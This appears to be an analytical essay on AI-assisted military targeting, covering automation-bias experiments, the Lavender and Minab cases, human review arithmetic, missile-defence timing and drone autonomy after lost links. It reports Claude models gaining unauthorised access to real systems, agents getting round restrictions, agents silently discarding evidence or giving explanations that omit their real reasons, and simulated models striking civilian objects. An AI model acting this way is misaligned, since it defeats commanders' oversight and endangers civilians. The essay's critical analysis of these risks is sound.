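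Choosing targets is a more ordinary part of military planning than deciding to start a war. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, three older models picked military actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects. Gemini 2.5 did so least, an average of 0.9 times per simulation, and Llama 3.1 did so most, an average of 3.5 times. The models also chose strikes with higher expected civilian casualties as the crises went on. Newer models may do better, and a real headquarters would have lawyers and a no-strike list. But the difference between the models shows that an army's choice of model affects how much risk to civilians it accepts.

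### Long tasks without help

The case against Amodei's claim is strongest in software, where models can work through a task by themselves. The California district court described Claude as able to carry out tasks without continuing user direction once it has access to tools. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The agency's use of Mythos suggests that the model can do useful work, but doesn't show how reliable it is.

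Planning and targeting can take many steps that depend on one another. Even if each step worked 99 per cent of the time, a model that could not recover from mistakes would complete a 50-step task only about 61 per cent of the time. To complete a long chain of mission steps dependably, a model has to notice when a step has failed and try something else.

A language model can usually detect and correct its errors more easily in software than on a battlefield. When a login fails, the model gets an error message and can try another password. A weapon that misidentifies a bus as a rocket launcher may get no such warning before it strikes.

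New models also arrive quickly. Payne's February 2026 study used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by September Chupilkin had tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A claim about what current models can't do may therefore be out of date within months.

An agent that can finish a task may also fail to stay within the task's limits. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An agent's ability to get round obstacles stops being useful when the obstacle is a restriction that its commander meant it to respect.

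Amodei's claim is probably still right about a frontier model that selects and attacks targets without review, since no public test shows a low enough rate of unintended engagements. The claim is weaker if it means that such models can't carry out long sequences of steps. The main doubts are whether they can identify targets correctly, handle unfamiliar conditions and stay within limits, and success at software tasks is little evidence that they can.

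Better tests will be hard to design. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents undermine the assumptions behind them. An agent with memory of earlier work may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. It may also use sources that were not part of the test. Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission and that ordinary software blocks certain actions. They also want test results to have an expiry date. This seems sensible, although they acknowledge that some of the necessary methods are not yet mature.

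### What the commander sees

Davidovic, who works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the auditing firm BABL AI, argues that when agents combine and interpret battlefield data, they settle most of a targeting question before a person decides it. The agent chooses which sensors to use and which reports to rely on. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals, and its memory of earlier events affects how it interprets new ones. It may also decide when to consult a person. If this argument is right, the Pentagon's assurance that people make the targeting decisions matters less.

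In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence of a suspect's guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files charges in good faith, and the suspect turns out to be innocent. The prosecutor makes the formal decision, but the officer's selection of evidence determines it. In the same way, a commander may carefully review a strike on a warehouse without knowing that an AI agent discarded a report of families sheltering there.

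Commanders have always depended on staff who filter information for them, and human staff also leave things out. But a commander can ask an officer why a report is missing and hold the officer responsible for the answer. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may not give the real reason. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations omitted the cues that had changed their answers.

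Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that no person can follow thousands of data streams in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. This reply is persuasive for continuous supervision of everything, but less so for a single proposed strike, because staff with enough time could open the original reports and search for others about the same building.

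Davidovic concludes that using language-model agents to combine data for lethal strikes is incompatible with the human judgment that governments say they want. This is too broad. If scouts have already found a rocket launcher and an agent only gathers the latest pictures of it, the commander has a separate source to check the agent against. The argument is strongest when the agent both proposes the target and selects the evidence about it. Even without automation bias, a reviewer who can catch a false report by checking its source has no obvious reason to look for a report that the agent left out.

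## Human review: when a person's approval prevents a wrong strike

The drone that searched among 1,000 vehicles raised 19 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Suppose an officer must approve each strike. If the officer stops 80 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the correct ones, the share of strikes aimed at military vehicles rises from 49 to 82 per cent. If a second officer in the same role stops only 20 per cent of the false alarms and 1 per cent of the correct ones, the share rises to 55 per cent. Both officers are in the loop, but the second approves strikes on about 16 civilian vehicles.

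| Reviewer | False alarms stopped | Correct alarms stopped | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Hurried | 20% | 1% | 19 | 16 | 55% |
| Distrustful | 80% | 45% | 10 | 4 | 73% |

Before review, the odds that an alarm is correct are 19 to 19.6, or about 0.97. Review multiplies those odds by the share of correct alarms the officer approves, divided by the share of false alarms the officer approves. This factor is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for the careful officer and 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, for the hurried one. An officer who refused half of all strikes by tossing a coin would have a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so an army can't prove that its reviews work by citing how often its officers refuse strikes.

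Careful review also isn't enough when very few of the vehicles on the list are military. On the road where only 2 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the careful officer would raise the share of correct strikes from 9 to 31 per cent, so more than two thirds would still be wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

These percentages are invented, and no comparable figures for real targeting officers are public. Whether a real officer is more like the careful one or the hurried one depends largely on the officer's time, workload, competence, access to independent information, and authority to refuse.

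A reviewer who doubts a strike needs time to get questions answered. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The officer's legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. In that time the adviser may be able to confirm that nobody has skipped a step, but could hardly find out who lives in a targeted house.

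More time helps little if the officer has only the data the software used. A second drone, a patrol or a recent map could reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the original picture. The Cove proposes that legal advisers first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which is probably the most useful question on its list.

A competent reviewer knows what a rocket launcher looks like and where the software tends to fail. For example, a reviewer who knows that developers trained the detector on pictures of open country will check its alarms more carefully in a town.

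Officers with the formal authority to refuse a strike may still have good reasons not to use it. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a commander who follows personal judgment and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the AI can say it was the most advanced tool available. If only refusals can damage a career, officers will approve strikes they doubt.

How much time a reviewer has for each target often depends on workload. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If the same staff had to review all of the AI's targets, they would have less than 1 per cent as much time for each. Armies may also cut the staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite an estimate that 20 people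 using the Maven system could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound. The distrustful officer in the table makes this error and misses almost half of the targets the detector found. Agreeing with a machine is not itself a sign of bias, because the machine may be right.

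Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

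Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. This rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

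These results are better evidence about who listens to AI than about who trusts it too much, because the main measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice from an adviser that had supposedly been tested extensively.

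Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. This time they checked how often wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct answer, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as practice scores, age and background in AI.

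Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this. West Point selects its students, and these cadets answered three years later than the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and acknowledge that they have not proved the cause.

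They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. They counted participants as following advice only if the participants changed their answer, and they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the answer already given. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after receiving matching advice would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice was included (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them). Leaving out the rounds with matching advice should have produced a far smaller total.

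The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good judgment, which it would be if the description were reliable. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong whichever description was given. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could therefore mislead the officers who pay attention to testing.

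Israeli military personnel showed more distrust in two experiments described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The 2,015 participants used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

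These findings usefully correct the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the experiments compared trust in software with trust in officers and did not test whether people catch mistakes. Soldiers could trust software less than they trust their colleagues and still approve too many of its errors. If more detail makes them approve more of the software's recommendations, that is an improvement only when the recommendations are sound.

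Reviewers are also likely to face harder conditions in war than in any of these experiments, where nobody had been awake for twenty hours and no superior was demanding more targets. Half of the AI advice the cadets received was wrong, whereas a targeting officer might see a hundred sound recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves, people may therefore find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

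### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This probably overstates what Aegis did. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The data were correct, but the crew still had to conclude from them that the aircraft was an airliner.

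In the vehicle example, the officer could only approve or stop strikes that software had proposed. The Vincennes crew's mistake was worse than wrongly approving one of those strikes, because the crew themselves decided to strike despite evidence against it in the machine's data. People can therefore be less cautious than the software, and a rule that lets software block a strike but never start one would sometimes save lives.

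During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, batteries of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings. The crews' habits thus made the system's errors more dangerous, so the accidents cannot be blamed on the software or its operators alone.

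The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also found that the Patriot battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so it had less outside information. An operator in that position could have refused to fire but would have had little basis for refusing, because the evidence came mostly from the system that had made the mistake. Refusing would also have been dangerous if the contact had been a missile. That makes the case harder than a strike on a parked vehicle, which can usually wait.

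### Lavender

The most disputed case of human review comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used software called Lavender to search data on suspected fighters. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had identified about 37,000 people as possible targets, and that officers sometimes approved a target after about 20 seconds. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary of the reports in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, lower-level operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and could not meaningfully check the lists.

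The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description. In a reply quoted by The Cove, it called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that such systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the reported figures "baseless in fact". *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, likewise describes a founding principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

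That principle doesn't settle the dispute, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has also formally made the decision. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on each would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. But 20 seconds could be enough for a final signature if analysts had already spent days on the file. To judge the review, outsiders would need to know what happened before those 20 seconds, which the two sides dispute.

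Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that level. If commanders accepted targets that were 90 per cent likely to be fighters, a list of 1,000 people would include about 100 who were not, before any review. A reviewer who followed the rules by approving everyone above the threshold would not remove any of those 100.

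The experiments with Israeli personnel do not disprove the reports about Lavender, because a soldier who questions an AI's recommendation in a study might approve it during a war, with a long list to finish and a commander waiting.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Some other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

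AI's role is less certain. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people who had taken part in the US military's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven then recommended it for attack. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note saying that the site was a school.

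No published official finding confirms Maven's role in the Iran school strike. In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to release the results of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October 23 the Pentagon had not published them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

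In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who held humans responsible. Their view fits Bloomberg's account better than the headline suggests. In that account, people failed to correct an old record, software turned it into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, more time alone might not have saved the school. An officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the military's own records would have found that they agreed, since the recommendation relied on those records. A public map or the missed note could have exposed the error, but the officer would have needed a reason to look for either.

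The same reasoning suggests that more automation could improve review. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that compares targets with services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Doing this for every target would be a useful check because the maps do not come from the military's records.

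American forces also made deadly targeting mistakes before Maven. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. The Minab case is therefore weak evidence that AI makes such mistakes more common. It may be difficult even to count the strikes that involved AI. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

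### Is the human in the loop an illusion?

Some critics conclude that human review often exists in name only. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the army loses much of the benefit of using AI if reviewers repeat its work, but that reviewers achieve little if they don't. The article accepts that people can catch obvious errors, but argues that they can't verify the AI's reasoning at the speed of an operation, so a reviewer who only signs off slows the attack without making it safer.

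Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the dilemma applies only to some targets. In the vehicle example, an officer who spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 vehicles would need about 83 hours. Spending the same time on each of the 39 alarms would take a little over three hours. The officer also doesn't need to understand why the network labeled a vehicle "rocket launcher", because a clear picture from another angle can show that it is a bus.

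Checking is much harder when the evidence consists of thousands of small clues. If software infers from phone records and contacts that a man belongs to an armed group, a photograph can't confirm it. A reviewer would have to go through much of the same material or find an independent source, such as an informant. The dilemma is most convincing for targets of this kind, which Lavender reportedly proposed.

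Kahn, who worked on both aircraft experiments, also believes that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), she points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn recommends training people, testing them together with the machine, and designing both the software and the organisation around their likely mistakes.

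The catapult example is a good argument against assuming that human intervention always helps, but it is a poor model for choosing targets. A launch is a short, repetitive task, the navy knows exactly what counts as a good result, and the computer does not have to decide whether anyone should die.

The evidence for Kahn's remedy is encouraging but limited. The cadets made less than half as many automation-bias errors as the public, though perhaps not because of their training. More detailed information changed how Israeli personnel responded to software, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether this helped them reject wrong targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely. A screen that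 displays "confidence 0.94" in large green figures may therefore be worse than one that displays the date of the last photograph and has the officer confirm what is in it.

Training reviewers to resist bad recommendations won't help with options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026) treats this as a separate problem from automation bias. Davidovic's discarded report about the warehouse is an example. An army can reduce the problem by assigning some staff to search the original reports for reasons not to strike.

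Supporters of AI-assisted targeting also lack good evidence from the field. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that the software caused the harm, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. But anyone who claims that software and human review together already spare civilians should have results to support that claim.

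An army could measure much of this itself by mixing old cases with known answers, some of them false, into its officers' review lists during exercises and counting how many true and false cases they stop. The results would replace the invented 80 and 5 per cent with real figures for its officers. Repeating the exercise with half the time for each case would show how much worse those figures get when officers have less time.

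## Speed and lost communications: when no one can approve each strike

An exercise can show how officers perform with half the usual time to decide, but some real attacks leave them almost none. A missile may hit a ship before anyone on board has understood the alarm. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator just before it reaches a tank. An army that needs three to six people for each attack drone may run short of people long before it runs short of drones. And an enemy that lets its weapons attack without approval may strike sooner and more often. If all of this is true, there is good reason to think that requiring approval for each strike would get soldiers and civilians killed, and might lose a war.

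The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that doubts the value of human review argues that software can shorten the work before a decision to almost nothing, but while a person makes the decision, "the cycle runs at human speed". It starts with cyber attacks, where delay matters a great deal. By one industry tracker's count, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. Missiles and drones also have to travel, so how much a person's decision slows the response depends on how long the journey takes.

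### Seconds against a missile

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile flies 5 metres above it. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres from the ship. (The distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres.) At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 93 seconds. A supersonic missile flying at 800 metres per second takes 35 seconds.

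The crew can't use all of that time to decide, because the ship's own missile needs some of it to reach the attacker. According to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), the Sea Sparrow, which became NATO's standard missile for this task, works best against targets 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres away and takes 6 to 25 seconds to reach them. The time left to approve a launch is (*R* − *d*)/*v* − *f*, where *R* is the distance at which the radar detects the attacker, *d* is the distance at which the ship's missile meets it, *v* is the attacker's speed and *f* is the flight time of the ship's missile.

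| Attacking missile | Detected at | Time to impact | Time to approve a hit at 6.5 km | Time to approve a hit at 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 28 km | 93 s | 47 s | 82 s |
| 800 m/s | 28 km | 35 s | 2 s | 27 s |
| 300 m/s | 10 km | 33 s | None | 22 s |
| 800 m/s | 10 km | 13 s | None | 5 s |

These times are upper limits, because the radar needs part of each to confirm that it is tracking a real object, and a nearby coast can hide a missile until it is well inside the horizon. A crew that uses all the time in the last column also gives up any chance of a second shot. In 47 seconds an officer could approve one launch but could hardly investigate a doubtful contact, and two seconds is too short for any considered decision. The Sea Sparrow's fire control is automatic, and people are there only to intervene.

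The Phalanx gun has even less time because it fires at shorter range. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before a Phalanx shot it down, according to GunMag Warehouse's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense*. At 300 metres per second, the missile was about five seconds from the ship. One proposal would guarantee five seconds for each human decision, which would have used up all the remaining time. Kunstmann's US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes these guns as designed for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Phalanx also performs more of the mission chain than the V2U because, according to the training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, it evaluates each threat and assesses the kill itself.

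Attack drones are slower, but so many can arrive at once that an officer has little time to approve each interception. A Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 180 kilometres per hour. A radar that detects one 20 kilometres away gives nearly seven minutes' warning, plenty of time for an officer to approve an interception. If 40 arrive together, the officer has ten seconds for each, and less after allowing for the interceptors' flight time.

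Russia launched about 5,300 drones of this type in October 2025, according to CSIS, or about 170 a day across Ukraine. People could approve every interception if the drones came at an even rate, but a saturation attack sends more drones at one place than the defenders there can handle.

### Objects in flight, people on the ground

The attacker determines how much time an army has to defend against missiles, but an army attacking a truck usually has more control over the timing. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes six minutes to reach a truck 10 kilometres away, and an officer can check the target during the flight. A rocket launcher that fires and drives off may leave only a few minutes, but that can be enough for approval if the staff are ready and the communications link works.

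Missile defence is also easier for reasons that have little to do with speed. An incoming missile is easy to recognise and has nobody on board. If the crew holds fire, they may die, whereas an attacker who holds fire usually loses only an opportunity. The crew is next to the gun, so jamming can't cut them off from it. Shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake remains a serious danger, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed.

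Even critics of autonomous weapons accept much of this. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against them, writes that the American exception for defence against sudden or massed attacks "may be legitimate", but objects to weapons that target people. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that dozens of armed forces use autonomous missile defences and that this use is broadly accepted.

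The American exception to senior review is broader than the argument from speed supports. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that since 2023 a supervised defensive weapon has not needed to be in the same place as the people it protects. He adds that the exception for weapons guarding uncrewed vehicles and vessels isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. An empty boat may have only seconds to stop a missile, but that doesn't explain why its weapons should need no senior review for slower threats.

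Calling a weapon defensive can also obscure what it shoots at. An automatic gun that fires at people to guard a base is defensive, but the time pressure is usually much lower. Someone running at 5 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, so a guard has time to look at the camera. A truck at 70 kilometres per hour is a much harder case because it covers that distance in about 26 seconds and may carry a bomb, or a family whose driver has not noticed the barrier. Soldiers make terrible mistakes in that situation, but a machine's faster reactions do not remove the need to identify who is in the truck.

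Automatic defence against drones is easier to justify than to build. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. But Varenikova (2026) reported in the *New York Times* in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, using AI for terminal guidance. That is a small number when thousands of these drones can arrive in a month.

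Lange (2026), a commentator who tests such equipment, writes that most demonstrations of interceptor drones end with few or no hits, and that Ukraine still employs thousands of people to operate its interceptors. Lange gives no failure rates and has strong opinions about the industry, but the claim fits Varenikova's figures. The argument for letting a machine fire within seconds is sound for a target like a Shahed, but cheap machines that can do so reliably mostly don't exist yet.

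### What a drone does when the link fails

Jamming is already a serious problem for attack drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told The Christian Science Monitor that most units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10 per cent. The official predicted hit rates of around 80 per cent with AI. CSIS similarly estimated that autonomous navigation raised success rates three- to fourfold, to about 70 to 80 per cent.

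The software has also spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. By mid-2026, Trench Art described it as widespread. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said of an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

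This is good evidence that drones need some independence from their operators, but it concerns drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose. A designer has to decide what a drone does after it loses its link, and the options differ greatly in how much they leave to software.

| Response to a lost link | What a person has approved | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | No further attack | The drone may get lost, lead the enemy to its crew or bring back a live warhead |
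| Abort by landing or crashing | No further attack | The strike fails, and the warhead may explode near someone |
| Continue to the chosen target | An attack on that target | The scene may change, or the software may start following another object |
| Search for a new target | At most an area and a kind of target | The drone may attack the wrong thing, and nobody can stop it |

Returning makes the most sense for drones that an army wants to use again, but it requires navigating without a link and often without GPS. Some Ukrainian drones and the newest Russian ones can match the ground below them to stored images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The same method could help a drone find its way home. For a cheap drone built to explode, aborting is more practical, and safest if the drone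 can disarm itself or reach empty ground.

Continuing an attack after the link is lost is usually defensible over a short distance. Breaking Defense gives the range of the Ukrainian guidance software as 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers in 4 to 36 seconds. A bus can pull up beside the target in that time, but the operator's information is at most about half a minute old. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, can also keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link, according to Just Security. The approval becomes less reliable the longer the pursuit lasts. After five minutes, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour may be 4 kilometres away, among people the operator never saw.

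A drone that loses its link and then searches for a new target is making another decision without human approval. At 100 kilometres per hour, it would fly about 17 kilometres in ten minutes. The UN panel that examined the Kargu-2 in Libya called this kind of capability "fire, forget and find", as quoted in *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

Jamming is a poor justification for such a search. It happens so often at the front that an emergency mode could operate on a large share of flights. The enemy also chooses where to jam, so Russian troops could switch on a jammer beside a village and make Ukrainian drones start searching for targets there.

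The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. The department's 2023 directive omits that sentence, but its definitions have a similar effect. A weapon with a mode for selecting new targets counts as autonomous, so it normally needs senior approval.

### Better links and earlier decisions

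An army can also make the link harder to break. Radio jamming does not affect a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, so its pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. For many short flights, though, it lets the army carry out the strike with a person still making the decision.

Satellite links can help at longer distances. Euromaidan Press reports that after Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, Ukraine greatly increased its medium-range strikes on Russian supply lines and Russia couldn't match them. Other changes may have contributed, but the episode suggests that a reliable connection can be a large military advantage. It also shows the risk of depending on a service that someone else can switch off. Russia is now trying to jam Ukraine's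 terminals, but more Ukrainian drones can lock on to targets without a live connection, and a $1.5 million jammer can't stop those drones by cutting their link.

When communications with a weapon won't last, a commander can decide before launch where and when it may attack, and what kind of target. This works well for ship defence, where the crew switches on the automatic mode when they expect missiles and switches it off when friendly aircraft approach. It can also work for an attack on air-defence radars in an area the commander has good information about. It is much less convincing for a drone that will look for trucks on a public road an hour after launch.

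This reply is a partial concession to the case for autonomy, since nobody approves the individual strike. But a person is still responsible for choosing conditions in which the software's mistakes should be rare. On Scharre's reading, the American directive rules out weapons with no limits on time and place, so US policy already requires some decision of this kind.

Acting quickly on a mistake also puts the side that fires at a military disadvantage. A missile battery that fires at decoys may have nothing left when the real attack arrives. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle leaves the intended target able to shoot and warns its crew to move. Speed is most valuable when the target would otherwise escape or strike first. In other cases, taking a minute to check may prevent a civilian's death and avoid wasting a drone.

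### Too few operators

Ukraine is already short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. When Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave. One brigade said it had lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week while Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, was hunting behind the front. Fedorov responded that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

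Operators can stay out of danger and still make the decisions. In late 2025 Ukrainian armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. A year earlier, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. CSIS says people operated all of those machines remotely.

Reducing the number of operators is harder, but approving strikes is a small part of their work. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may approve the software's suggestions without really checking them. Yet spending ten minutes on each one would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. Ukraine would need more people to cover nights, busy periods and cases that take much longer. Even several hundred reviewers would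 be a modest number for an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

Terminal guidance and autonomous navigation offer much larger savings. According to CSIS, they can reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. New operators can learn the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day. Saving manpower is therefore a strong reason to let software fly drones, but a much weaker reason to let it choose whom to attack.

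### An enemy without the same limits

Governments are competing to develop autonomous weapons. Russia's plans for 2030 include making 130,000 large drones and training 15,500 AI specialists each year, according to a CSIS study of Russia. In the United States, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule that officials set for it two months later. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and compare the advantage of having the first orchestration software for autonomous warfare to that of having the first nuclear weapon.

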